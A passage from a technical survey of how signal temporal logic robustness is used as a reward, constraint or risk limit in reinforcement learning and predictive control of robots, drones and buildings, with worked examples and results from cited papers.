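| Grid: reach a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: two goals in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
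| Grid: repeated patrol | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Grid: reach a goal, avoid hazards | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Continuous: reach a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Continuous: reach a goal, avoid hazards | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Rewarding margin worked at least as well as rewarding success alone on every task, and far better on the two that required several visits. This is stronger evidence for partial credit than the original Q-learning experiment. But the automaton reward nearly matched margin on the task of reaching two goals in order, so a learner can also get much of the benefit from a record of its progress. On the last task, margin alone failed completely. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner attribute this to a conflict between avoiding hazards and approaching the goal, which the curriculum eases by teaching the agent to reach the goal first.

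Margin rewards have also worked on a physical robot. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, trained a Baxter robot to put a slice of bread into a toaster. They used a logic similar to STL that does not require deadlines. Their algorithm samples whole runs and shifts the policy toward the better ones, so it needs only one reward at the end of each run, which avoids the conversion problem.

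The robot had to keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot, then open it, without hitting the table or the toaster. After 800 practice attempts of about six seconds each, the policy trained on margin succeeded in all 10 trials. A policy trained on a hand-written reward, a weighted sum of distances and gripper position, never learned when to open the gripper. In two earlier simulations with a jointed arm, a carefully tuned reward of this kind did about as well as margin on the simpler task but much worse when the arm had to visit three goals in order. The toaster trials are better evidence because the simulations scored every policy by its margin, which favors the policy trained on margin.

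Li and colleagues argue that shadowing helps the learner, because the minimum depends only on the worst condition and so the learner concentrates on improving that one. They add that this works only if the conditions have comparable scales, since otherwise the learner may focus on only one of them. Scale is therefore a problem for learners as well as planners. The gripper's position ranged from 0 to 100, so they rescaled it by hand to match the distances.

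A learner that can differentiate through a simulator gets a gradient from a failed run as well as a score. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) calculate how a small change in each action would have changed a smoothed robustness score, and use the result to adjust the policy. They train 64 policies together. Policies that behave alike share improvements, while an extra term pushes the policies apart to explore different solutions.

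The tests covered six simulated tasks for a small drone and a robot arm. In "Unlock", for example, the drone must hover in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second region within the next 2 seconds, and then return home. It must not enter the second region early. The method succeeded in 87.7% of runs, while three standard algorithms trained on step-by-step rewards written with an AI coding tool succeeded in at most 0.02%. The method had the highest average success rate on five of the six tasks.

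Two further comparisons separate the effect of the margin from the effect of the search. One replaces the robustness score with the AI-written step-by-step reward but keeps the rest of the method. The other trains a single policy instead of 64.

| Drone task | Full method | Step-by-step reward | Single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 87.7% | 45.2% | 0% |
| Go to a region chosen by a random cue | 71.9% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
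| Hit a ball into a target | 11.3% | 0% | 4.0% |

Margin gradients helped, but on Unlock they achieved nothing without a population of policies for exploration. Results on Unlock also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 20 percentage points for the full method and 33 for the step-by-step reward. On a real drone, the policy for the random cue succeeded in 37 of 60 attempts, and a policy for the ball task succeeded in 1 of 60.

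Zheng and colleagues did not train their method on success alone, so their experiment compares margin with other graded rewards, not with satisfaction. Neither they nor Krsmanović and Finkbeiner report the trained agents' margins or how much time or energy the agents used. Their success rates therefore don't show whether the agents went to extremes to increase a margin that was already sufficient.

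### Rewards that track progress

A reward machine gives an agent memory and partial credit without rewarding margin. Its few states record how far the agent has got with the task, and it gives a reward when the agent makes progress. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL to decide when the machine changes state. They argue that the score of a long specification is a poor step-by-step reward, because its value partway through a run is a weak predictor of how the run will end. They prefer to compare the scores of short formulas with thresholds and give fixed rewards.

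In one task from Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, a cart balancing a pole has to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step once it has reached A, and 10 per step in B. In some training runs the cart reached A and never left, for a total reward of about 800, compared with about 3,000 for a successful run. The researchers then wrote an STL formula for being stuck, which is true if the cart stays on the left for 300 consecutive steps, and ended the episode whenever the formula was true. With this change, the agent learned the full task in all ten training runs. Fixed rewards give the agent no reason to seek extra margin, but the designer again has to choose their values by hand, which is one of the things STL was meant to avoid.

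Bozkurt and colleagues build the machine from the specification automatically. In their example, a signal must eventually enter the range from 3 to 5, and whenever it leaves, it must return within one time unit. Each departure starts a clock. If the signal returns in time, the machine's branch for that departure moves to an accepting state, and if not, to a rejecting one. The learner receives the clock readings and the weight on each branch, which need much less memory than the full history. At each step it receives a reward proportional to the total weight on accepting states. This total cannot exceed 1, and Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected total of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1.

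The weights act as a capped measure of margin. At 3.1, the signal is 0.1 inside the range, so the machine assigns 60% of the weight to being inside and 40% to being outside. Half of the outside part starts a clock, and the other half continues as before. Once the signal is 0.5 or more inside the range, it counts as fully inside, and extra margin has no further effect. In a yes-or-no version, the signal is always either fully inside or fully outside.

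Totals below 1 are harder to interpret, because the machine averages over branches. For example, a policy that always meets exactly one of two equally weighted requirements earns about 0.5 without ever satisfying the specification. A policy that meets both in 40% of its runs and neither in the rest earns only about 0.4.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested both versions in five simulated environments, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. In each, a position x had to go above 3 and later below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder task also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of reaching either target. The largest possible margin is 1.5, which requires turning around exactly at 4.5 and −4.5. The capped margin in these tests levels off at 1, so any turning point from 4 to 5 gets full credit on the positive side.

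They compared the machines with agents that received the current robustness score as a reward at every step. Those agents had either a list of the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x or a recurrent neural network that learns what to remember. They matched the machines in only one environment on the simpler task and did much worse on the harder one. The agents differed from the machines in memory as well as reward, so these results do not show that robustness is a bad reward. The machines tracked every deadline for the learner, while the other agents had to work out from past positions how much time was left. A fair test would give an agent the machine's memory and the robustness reward.

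The two versions of the machine share the same memory and learning algorithm, so this comparison is cleaner. The yes-or-no version satisfied the specification almost as often as the capped-margin version, but generally with smaller margins. These results come from learning curves for five training runs per method. The researchers smoothed the curves with a filter that keeps the highest recent value, which makes every method look somewhat better. In these tasks, a learner with information about what remained to be done hardly needed graded margins to satisfy the specification, and rewarding a capped margin was enough to give it some room to spare.

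## Simulations that require a fixed margin and optimize something else

A planner that treats the specification as a constraint solves the problem

minimize J subject to ρ(φ) ≥ ε,

where J is a cost such as energy and ε is the required margin. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this form with ε practically zero, for tasks such as controlling the climate of a building. But they maximize the score when the user supplies no cost. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (2022) lists the negative of the robustness score as one possible cost, alongside control energy. The constraint therefore discourages needless margin only if the cost measures something else.

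### Where the cheapest run stops

Suppose a robot on a line has five one-second moves, each of at most 3 m, to get at least 10 m from its start. Its margin is the distance D it covers minus 10, and its energy use is the sum of the squares of its moves. Equal moves cover a given distance with the least energy, D²/5 units. Since this energy rises with D, the lowest-energy run with a margin of at least ε covers exactly 10 + ε meters.

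| Objective | Distance (m) | Margin (m) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least energy, ε = 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Least energy, ε = 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 22.05 |
| Largest margin | 15 | 5 | 45 |

Now suppose each move can fall short by up to 0.1 m. If the robot follows its plan without corrections, the shortfalls can total 0.5 m, so it needs a margin of ε = 0.5, which takes 10% more energy than no margin. Maximizing the margin more than doubles the energy and gives no further protection against these shortfalls. A robot that measures its position and replans after each move can make up for every shortfall except the last. It needs a margin of only 0.1 m, as long as it can move faster to catch up, and it uses energy to correct the earlier shortfalls only if they happen.

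Sadraddini and Belta (2015), in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, derive the margin from the disturbances in this way for any linear system. For each predicate and each future step, their controller calculates the lowest value that disturbances within a known bound could cause. It then requires the specification to hold with all these values at once. In effect, each predicate gets its own ε, which grows with the number of steps ahead, so predicates measured in meters and in meters per second don't need a common ε. The method is conservative because the worst values may not be able to occur together.

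In the simulations, a position had to visit each of the ranges 2 to 4 and −4 to −2 at least once in any five consecutive steps, with as little control effort as possible. Without disturbances, the run that used the least effort only touched the edges of the ranges, and its score was always zero. With random disturbances of up to 0.2 per step, a controller that did not account for them sometimes violated the specification. The controller with derived margins went further into the ranges and kept its score above zero.

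Each setting had only one run of 30 steps, but a theorem supports the last result. If the controller finds a solution at every step, the specification holds under every allowed disturbance. The plans of Haghighi and colleagues, which had neither a derived margin nor any correction during execution, often failed on a similar task with a different system and noise.

### Learning the price of a constraint

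A reinforcement learner cannot check a constraint in advance. Lagrangian relaxation replaces the constraint with a price, called the Lagrange multiplier and written κ, and adjusts the price until the learner meets the constraint. With ε = 0.5, the robot on the line would maximize

−D²/5 + κ(D − 10.5).

The robot's best distance is D = 2.5κ. At κ = 3 it covers 7.5 m, 3 m too little. If κ rises by 0.2 for each missing meter at every step, it goes from 3 to 3.6, 3.9 and 4.05, and approaches 4.2, where the robot covers exactly 10.5 m. If the robot went too far, κ would fall. At the final κ, one more centimeter of margin takes about 0.04 units of energy.

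Ikemoto and Ushio apply the method to neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*. Their constrained problem is

maximize J(π) subject to J_STL(π) ≥ l.

J(π) is the expected sum of rewards for saving fuel and staying in the working area. J_STL(π) is the expected sum of the yes-or-no rewards of Aksaray and colleagues, and l is a threshold that the designer sets. Both sums multiply a reward k steps ahead by 0.99ᵏ. The constraint thus concerns how often and how early the robot satisfies the inner formula, not its margin. The relaxed objective is J(π) + κ[J_STL(π) − l], with κ at least zero, and training goes as follows:

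1. At first the policy trains on the STL reward alone, so that it gathers examples of success. Meanwhile, two networks learn to predict the two sums.
2. After this pre-training, the policy shifts toward actions with a higher predicted value of J + κJ_STL.
3. The multiplier rises while the predicted J_STL is below l and falls while it is above.
4. The second and third steps repeat, and the two networks keep learning from recorded experience.

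Ikemoto and Ushio ran their test on a simulated two-wheeled robot with slightly noisy movements. In one task, the robot must visit two square regions at least once in every 100 steps. In the other, it must enter either region by step 450 and stay for 50 steps. They trained ten policies for each setting.

Pre-trained policies came close to the threshold in both tasks. Without pre-training, policies took much longer in the first task and stayed far below the threshold in the second. When the robot has rarely satisfied the specification, κ rises and the policy then ignores fuel. The experiment does not compare these policies with one trained without the constraint or one that maximizes margin, so it does not measure how much fuel the constraint form saves. Fuel rewards did improve after pre-training ended and fuel entered the objective.

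The learned policies ended near the threshold, just as the robot on the line stops at 10.5 m. A policy this close to the threshold depends on accurate predictions. One of the three learning algorithms Ikemoto and Ushio compared, DDPG, ended far below the threshold. The other two met it, and both use a technique that keeps the networks from overestimating future rewards. When Ikemoto and Ushio removed the technique from one of them, its performance on the specification also fell once fuel was added to the objective. Overestimation makes a violated constraint look satisfied. A stricter l leaves some room for such errors but requires more fuel.

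### What a constraint on an average leaves open

Even a policy that truly meets J_STL ≥ l can violate the specification, as a calculation for the patrol task shows. The robot loses 1 point, before discounting, at every step when its last 100 positions do not include both regions. With discounting, the total lies between −100 and 0, and the threshold is −40. A robot that first completes both visits at step 40 but later stops patrolling, so that every check after step 400 fails, scores about −35 and meets the constraint, because discounting makes everything after step 400 worth less than 2 points. Conversely, a robot that first completes both visits at step 99 and then patrols on schedule satisfies the specification but scores −63 and fails the constraint.

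The second task has a similar mismatch. A single 50-step stay satisfies the specification but earns at most 1 point, short of the threshold of 35. The constraint in effect requires the robot to complete its stay by about step 103 and then remain there until the end.

Because the threshold applies to the average over runs, a policy can also meet it when half of its runs do not, for example if half score −30 and half score −50. A constraint on expected robustness would have the same problem. Constraints on the probability of violation or on the worst runs address it directly.

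*ILCL* (2025), a method that learns temporal-logic constraints from demonstrations, also trains its policies with a Lagrangian. It bases part of the constraint's cost on the size of the violation, clipped at an upper limit. Reducing a violation can therefore lower the cost, but a run that already satisfies the constraint gains nothing from extra margin.

### Requiring tolerance for delay

A designer can also set the threshold on time robustness, the number of steps by which events can shift without changing whether the specification is satisfied. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, consider only delays. Their first objective is to maximize the probability that a run tolerates a delay of at least δ steps. Their second objective is still to maximize margin. They take each run's lowest ordinary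 robustness score over all delays up to δ and maximize the average of these scores across runs.

They trained a simulated warehouse robot on both objectives with Q-learning. In one task it had to reach a storage area within 14 steps and stay there for two, with δ = 2. In the other it had to keep visiting two cells, with δ = 1. They then tested each policy in 1,000 runs.

| Task | Objective | Satisfied | Tolerated a delay of δ | Average margin | Average time robustness (steps) |
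|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach storage | Probability of tolerating δ | 96.7% | 96.3% | 0.994 | 8.8 |
| Reach storage | Average margin under delay | 95.7% | 95.0% | 1.274 | 8.2 |
| Repeated visits | Probability of tolerating δ | 64.8% | 55.0% | 0.043 | −3.8 |
| Repeated visits | Average margin under delay | 65.7% | 56.8% | 0.079 | −3.6 |

The differences in satisfaction and delay tolerance are small enough to be due to chance. The difference in margin on the first task is clearer. There, the second objective drove the robot to the center of the storage area, but this did not make the robot more reliable in these tests.

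The first objective required a tolerance of two steps, but its policy averaged 8.8 on the same task. The conversion to rewards probably caused this. Wang and colleagues use the exponential rewards of Aksaray and colleagues, so the robot gains by arriving early and staying until the end. A threshold in the objective does not limit the behavior if rewards keep accumulating after the run reaches it. The simulations contained no delays, so the tolerance figures come from checking shifted versions of the recorded runs.

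### Funnels and tubes still reward the center

Funnel rewards tighten a requirement as a deadline approaches. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, set a floor under the score of the condition that the system must currently meet. The reward at each step is

current score − floor(t), with floor(t) = ρ_max − γ(t).

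Here ρ_max is the highest possible score and γ(t) shrinks exponentially. The floor starts at the lowest possible score and reaches zero when the condition has to hold. The learner needs the time as input but not its past positions. In a navigation task, a robot trained on the current score without a floor failed to learn.

The reward rises one for one with the score up to ρ_max, so the funnel is not only a constraint. The floor also keeps rising after it passes zero. In a pendulum task, the angle and angular velocity had to stay within 0.05 of their targets, so the best possible score was 0.05. By the end of the first holding period, the floor was at about 0.038, so the funnel required about three quarters of the largest possible margin.

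Accordingly, a trained robot that had to stay between 2 and 5 m from a point settled midway between those limits. In another task, where a robot had to stay within 1 m of a point, its smallest margin at any moment was 0.938 m, compared with 0.102 m for a robot trained by the method of Venkataraman and colleagues, which rewards only satisfaction. Saxena and colleagues present this as greater robustness, and training took almost the same time with both methods. But both robots satisfied the specification, and Saxena and colleagues state no disturbance in this comparison that would make the extra 0.8 m useful.

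Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a paper from September, replace the funnel with a spatiotemporal tube. A separate program first computes a region for each moment such that any run inside the regions satisfies the whole specification. The tube takes care of deadlines, obstacles and choices between targets, and the learner only has to stay inside it. For a round tube with center c(t) and radius r(t), the reward is

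k × ( r(t) − distance from x to c(t) ),

where k is a positive constant. For a box-shaped tube, it is a weighted sum over the coordinates of the distance to the nearer side.

The tube limits where the agent may be, but both rewards peak at its center. An agent already safely inside still gets more reward by moving toward the center, and neither formula penalizes energy use. Capping the reward at a set distance from the tube's edge would let the agent save energy inside the tube, but Jagabathula and colleagues do not test this.

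They trained agents for three simulated systems:

- A wheeled Turtlebot had to stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds and reach another between 33 and 35 seconds while avoiding two obstacles. It satisfied the specification after about an hour of training.
- A cart had to swing up a pole within 5 seconds and keep it within 15 degrees of vertical. It also had to hold a position between 4 and 5 from 10 to 12 seconds, and between −4 and −3 from 18 to 20 seconds.
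- A spacecraft had to pass through one of two intermediate regions, reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. The learned controller kept its control input within a limit of 700, which an earlier controller based on formulas exceeded.

The cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds, then returned. Leaving the tube does not necessarily violate the specification, because staying inside is only one safe way to satisfy it, and Jagabathula and colleagues report that the run satisfied the specification. They count the smooth recovery as an advantage over controllers whose formulas stop working outside the tube. They acknowledge that even a brief exit could cause a collision in a safety-critical system, and that their method has no formal guarantee against it.

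The box-shaped reward may have contributed to the exit. It sums over the coordinates, so a pole angle well inside its limits can offset a cart position slightly outside its own, and the total can stay positive. Taking the minimum over the coordinates would prevent this but would introduce shadowing.

### When the required margin is out of reach

A fixed margin ε that is too large can leave a controller with no plan, even though a less cautious plan might have worked. Sadraddini and Belta ran into this problem when they raised the disturbance bound from 0.2 to 0.5 in the task with two ranges. By their equations, such disturbances can shift the position by 0.5 after one step and 1.25 after two, but the center of each range is only 1 from its edges, so no plan can guarantee a visit two or more steps ahead. This calculation ignores the corrections that the controller would make in the meantime,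 so planning fewer steps ahead makes the requirement easier to meet, and they did find better runs that way.

Sadraddini and Belta handle infeasible problems with a nonnegative slack variable ζ. The controller adds ζ to the value of every predicate and adds Mζ to the objective it minimizes, where M is a large number. In the five-move example, the last bit of margin takes 4.2 units of energy per meter. With M = 4, the penalty for giving up the reserve is smaller than the energy saved, so the robot would stop at 10 m with no reserve. With any M above 4.2, it keeps the full reserve whenever it can. If its top speed allowed only 10 m, it would get as close to 10.5 m as possible, regardless of the energy required. A large enough M therefore makes the controller minimize violation first and the original objective second. Sadraddini and Belta used M = 100,000. When they limited the control input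 so tightly that no run could satisfy the specification, the position still swung as far toward the two ranges as it could.

Requiring ζ to be nonnegative keeps this controller from maximizing robustness. Sadraddini and Belta note that without this constraint it would do so, because the objective would reward any extra margin. Even with the constraint, the controller maximizes the worst-moment score whenever violation is unavoidable, so shadowing returns. A shared slack also loosens conditions that don't need loosening. In an example from *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016), one condition falls short by 5, and a shared slack loosens both conditions by 5. The paper instead gives each predicate its own slack and minimizes the sum.

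Some requirements can be relaxed in time but not in space. A robot that has to pick up an object must reach it, but may be able to arrive late. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) keeps the predicates fixed and changes the time intervals as little as possible. The planner minimizes the average relaxation across subtasks, where 0 means no change and 1 means the subtask is removed. A run that needs no relaxation already has the best value, so the robot gains nothing by staying longer than necessary.

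In the paper's test, a robot had to visit region A between steps 32 and 42, stay in region C from step 47 to step 67, and visit region B between steps 77 and 87, but it could not do all three. The paper compares its planner with two that maximize time robustness.

| Objective | Visit to A | Stay in C | Visit to B | Average relaxation | Solver time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least relaxation | 4 steps early | 53 to 67 | 2 steps late | 0.277 | 39 |
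| Tolerance for running early | On time | 59 to 65 | 8 steps late | 0.465 | 1,119 |
| Tolerance for running late | 11 steps early | 50 to 62 | On time | 0.461 | 633 |

The first planner's lower average is expected, because only that planner minimizes it. The actual changes are more informative, totaling 12 steps for the first planner compared with 22 and 19 for the other two. The time-robustness planners' objectives depend only on the worst violation in one direction, so reducing the other violations would not improve them.

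In a second test, the best plan was to give up on one subtask. A position had to stay at or above 5 from steps 15 to 25, drop to −5 or below between steps 35 and 45, and return to 5 or above between steps 75 and 85. The planner that maximized time robustness tried to limit the first delay and missed all three requirements. Buyukkocak and Aksaray's planner dropped the first requirement and met the other two on time. But its average counts every subtask equally, so it would drop a safety rule as readily as any other subtask. A designer who uses it has to keep the safety rules as separate constraints that the planner cannot relax.

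## Limits on the probability and risk of violation

A required margin guarantees satisfaction only if the disturbances have a known bound. Many disturbances have no bound, or one so large that no plan can allow for it. The designer then has to decide how much chance of failure to accept. A limit on the mean margin doesn't cap that chance, because large margins on some runs can offset violations on others. The designer needs a limit on the lower end of the distribution of margins.

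### Three limits on the lower end

Call the negative of a run's margin its loss, so that a violation is a positive loss. For an allowed risk r, such as 0.2, the usual limits use these quantities:

- A chance constraint requires Pr( margin ≥ ε ) ≥ 1 − r. With ε = 0, it limits the probability of violation to r.
- Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number a for which Pr( loss ≤ a ) ≥ 1 − r.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the minimum over a of a + E[ max(loss − a, 0) ] / r. If losses vary continuously, it is the average loss over the worst fraction r of runs.

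Suppose each of three policies produces ten equally likely margins:

| Policy | Margins, from worst to best | Mean | Satisfied | VaR, r = 0.2 | CVaR, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.1, −0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | −3, −1, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2 | 0.7 | 80% | −0.5 | 2.0 |

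VaR here is the third-worst margin with its sign changed, so it does not depend on how badly the two worst runs fail. CVaR is the average loss of those two runs, so it differs between B and C. The mean ranks the policies in the opposite order from CVaR.

Requiring VaR ≤ 0 is the same as requiring satisfaction with probability at least 1 − r, so all three policies pass at r = 0.2. At r = 0.1 the VaRs are −0.2, 0.1 and 1, so only A passes. A designer who minimizes VaR at r = 0.2, instead of limiting it, would choose B or C over A, although A never fails. An agent that optimizes a quantile of the margin still benefits from extra margin, while one that only has to keep the quantile within a limit stops benefiting once it meets the limit.

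CVaR is never lower than VaR, so requiring CVaR ≤ 0 is stricter than requiring VaR ≤ 0. CVaR also depends on the sizes of the margins, which brings back the problem of units.

### A chance constraint on the whole specification

In *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2017) limit the probability that a linear system violates an STL formula over N steps. They use model predictive control with a fixed end time, so each plan is one step shorter than the last. Each plan minimizes expected cost while keeping the probability that the whole run, including the steps already taken, violates the formula at or below r/N.

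They prove that if every planning problem has a solution, the run satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − r. This bound is looser than necessary. If a solution exists at every step of every run, the last plan alone limits the violation probability to r/N, because its constraint covers the whole run.

The exact probability of satisfying a formula is hard to compute, so the controller uses approximations. For an "and" of n conditions, it lets each condition fail with at most 1/n of the allowed probability, so the failure probabilities add up to no more than the total. Each condition becomes a linear inequality on the planned inputs. If the noise is normally distributed, the inequality is exact and requires the mean margin to be at least a certain number of standard deviations. If only the range of the noise and limits on its mean are known, the controller uses the Chernoff–Hoeffding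 inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of bounded random terms is far from its mean.

In the test, a controller had to keep a room above a reference temperature whenever it was occupied, over 24 half-hour steps, with r = 0.1. Each plan's probability of failure was therefore limited to 0.1/24, or about 0.4%. If the room were occupied at all 24 steps, the limit for each step would be 1/24 of that, or 1 in 5,760. The mean temperature would then have to be 3.6 standard deviations above the reference, compared with 1.3 for a single condition with a 10% limit.

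The rule for "eventually" is even more conservative. It splits the required probability equally among the possible times of first success. With two possible times and a 90% requirement, the first success must come at each time with probability at least 45%, so a plan that is certain to succeed at the first time fails. An unequal split would avoid this problem, and Farahani and colleagues note that their equal split over planning steps is arbitrary. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) explains that setting the split in advance often makes a controller conservative, and that letting the optimizer choose it can help.

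In 200 simulations the room never fell below the reference, so the true violation rate is very likely under 1.5%, although the designers allowed 10%. The controller still used only 2.5 kWh of fan energy on average, compared with 12.2 kWh for a robust controller that planned for the worst disturbance in a truncated range. Fan energy grows with the cube of the airflow, so the difference corresponds to the robust controller using about 1.7 times as much airflow. A single plan without feedback used 1,337 kWh.

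Farahani and colleagues also put expected robustness in the cost, but their experiment doesn't show the effect of maximizing it. They replace the expected loss with an upper bound, which for this task is a sum of even powers of the gap between the temperature and the reference. The bound grows whether the room is too warm or too cold, so minimizing it discourages extra margin.

### A risk limit on each condition

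Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020), in *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply the limit to each predicate at each moment. With "and" and "always", every condition has to meet its limit, while with "or" and "eventually", one is enough. The planner works with the average run and tightens each predicate to

margin of the average run − Δ × standard deviation of the margin ≥ 0, with Δ = √( (1 − r)/r ).

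This Δ is large enough for every distribution with the given mean and variance. At r = 0.1 it is 3, while 1.28 is enough for a normal distribution. At r = 0.01 it is 9.95, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution.

A limit on the probability of violating each condition is weaker than the same limit on the whole specification. If a vehicle must avoid an obstacle at 16 moments and has an independent 10% chance of failing at each, it fails at least once in 81% of runs. Farahani and colleagues avoid this by dividing the allowed risk among the conditions.

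Safaoui and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles that had to avoid a square obstacle and stay close together while the first vehicle reached a square goal. The noise came from a distribution that produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. They set r to 0.1 for the obstacle and 0.5 for the goal, and minimized control effort plus distance to the goal. When the planner ignored the noise, the first vehicle missed the goal in 84 of 100 simulations, and a vehicle hit the obstacle in some runs. With tightened predicates, the first vehicle reached the goal in 98 of 100 simulations.

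The tightening acts as a required margin that grows with the predicted uncertainty. The result shows that such a margin is much better than none, but not whether a well-chosen fixed margin would have done as well. The researchers also stopped increasing the tightening after one second of prediction, so the later part of each plan lacks full protection.

A robot can sometimes reduce its uncertainty instead of staying farther from a limit. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, October 2026) plans for robots whose position measurements are more accurate in some places. Suppose the average position has a margin of 0.5 m and the position error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. At a 5% risk, the guaranteed margin is 0.5 − 1.645 × 0.3, or less than 1 cm. If the robot first passes a place that reduces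 the standard deviation to 0.1 m, the guaranteed margin is 0.34 m with the same average path.

In the simulations, the robot made such detours without being instructed to gather information. The planner finds the global optimum of its model, which assumes that future measurements will equal their predicted values. Its objective rewards a larger guaranteed margin as well as lower effort. If the margin were fixed and the objective only minimized effort, the robot would detour only when the risk limit required it.

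### Violations between time steps

A plan that meets every condition at sampled times can still violate one in between. In *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022), the planner tightens each predicate twice. The first tightening accounts for randomness, with the same Δ as before. The second accounts for the time between samples and equals the time step multiplied by the fastest rate at which the system's mean and covariance can change.

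The planner first chooses a feedback rule, which fixes how the uncertainty develops. It then looks for a sequence of regions that satisfies the specification and computes the inputs with the least effort for each move. Every plan it finds meets the risk limits on the individual predicates, but it may fail to find a plan when one exists. In one illustration, the tightening for time was 0.57 even with steps of 0.01 seconds, while the tightening for a 10% risk was 0.30. The first number is large because it is calculated as if the system always changed at its fastest possible rate. When this leaves no solution, Safaoui and colleagues suggest dropping the second tightening at a few samples near the start and end of a move, which gives up part of the guarantee.

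In one tested plan, a robot traveled repeatedly between two goals for 49 seconds. The allowed risk was 10% for violating conditions such as avoiding obstacles and 40% for crossing the outer boundary. In 10,000 simulations, the robot never hit an obstacle and crossed the boundary in 0.3% of runs, so the plan was far more cautious than the designers asked for. The paper doesn't measure how much effort a less cautious plan would have saved.

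### Estimating risk from sampled runs

Simulations can also measure the risk of a policy whose distribution of margins is unknown. Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022) define STL robustness risk in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* by applying a risk measure, such as VaR, to the negative of a run's true distance from violation. In practice they use the standard score, which is never greater than that distance, so the substitution can only raise the estimated risk.

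To estimate VaR, the method simulates n independent runs and sorts their losses. Because the observed fraction of runs below any given loss may differ from the true one, it adds √( ln(2/c) / (2n) ) to the required fraction 1 − r. The loss at that higher fraction is an upper bound on VaR with confidence at least 1 − c. Here r is the share of future runs that may do worse than the bound, and c is the maximum chance that an unlucky sample made the bound wrong.

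The example is a hospital robot that has to make two deliveries while avoiding two areas where people work, whose exact positions are uncertain. The comparison covers six paths, with 6,500 simulations and c = 0.001. The table gives the bounds as margins.

| Path | Margin if both areas are where expected | Margin in at least 90% of runs | In at least 95% | In at least 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
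| 1 | −0.15 | −0.336 | −0.395 | −0.539 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.162 | −0.220 | −0.336 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.149 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

Paths 3 to 6 have the same ordinary margin, but path 3 comes much closer to violation when the areas move. Path 6 has the lowest risk. If the hospital requires only 97.5% reliability, paths 3 to 6 all qualify, and the hospital can choose the shortest of them.

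The method needs many runs to certify that failures are rare. With 6,500 runs, the allowance is 2.4 percentage points, so the last column depends on the sixth-worst run of each path, and the sample can't certify any bound at 98%. A bound at 99% would need about 38,000 runs, partly because the allowance covers every value of r at once. If the goal is only to show with the same confidence that a policy fails less than 1% of the time, 688 runs without a failure are enough.

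The confidence level also applies to only one policy at a time. With six paths, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 0.6%. An optimizer that compares a thousand policies this way could easily select one whose sampled runs went well by chance, so the designer should test the chosen policy on new runs.

*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) extends the method to CVaR for scores in a fixed range. With 6,500 runs, r = 0.05 and c = 0.001, the allowance is 35% of the range's width. Reducing the allowance to 5% would take about 320,000 runs. The paper suggests clipping scores to narrow the range, since every score below the lower limit is already a violation. But clipping discards information about how severe violations are, which CVaR is meant to measure. Clipping at ±0.5 would reduce policy C's CVaR from 2 to 0.5.

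Designers can treat delays in the same way. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas, 2022) applies risk measures to the number of steps by which a signal can shift. It proves that extra timing errors raise the risk by at most the size of the largest error. For example, if 95% of runs tolerate a shift of five steps and new delays never exceed three, at least 95% of the delayed runs still tolerate a further shift of two steps. The paper also distinguishes between shifting all parts of a signal together and shifting them separately. In its example, two quantities that must stay close can shift together by 12 steps but separately by only 3.

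### A filter for an aircraft's throttle

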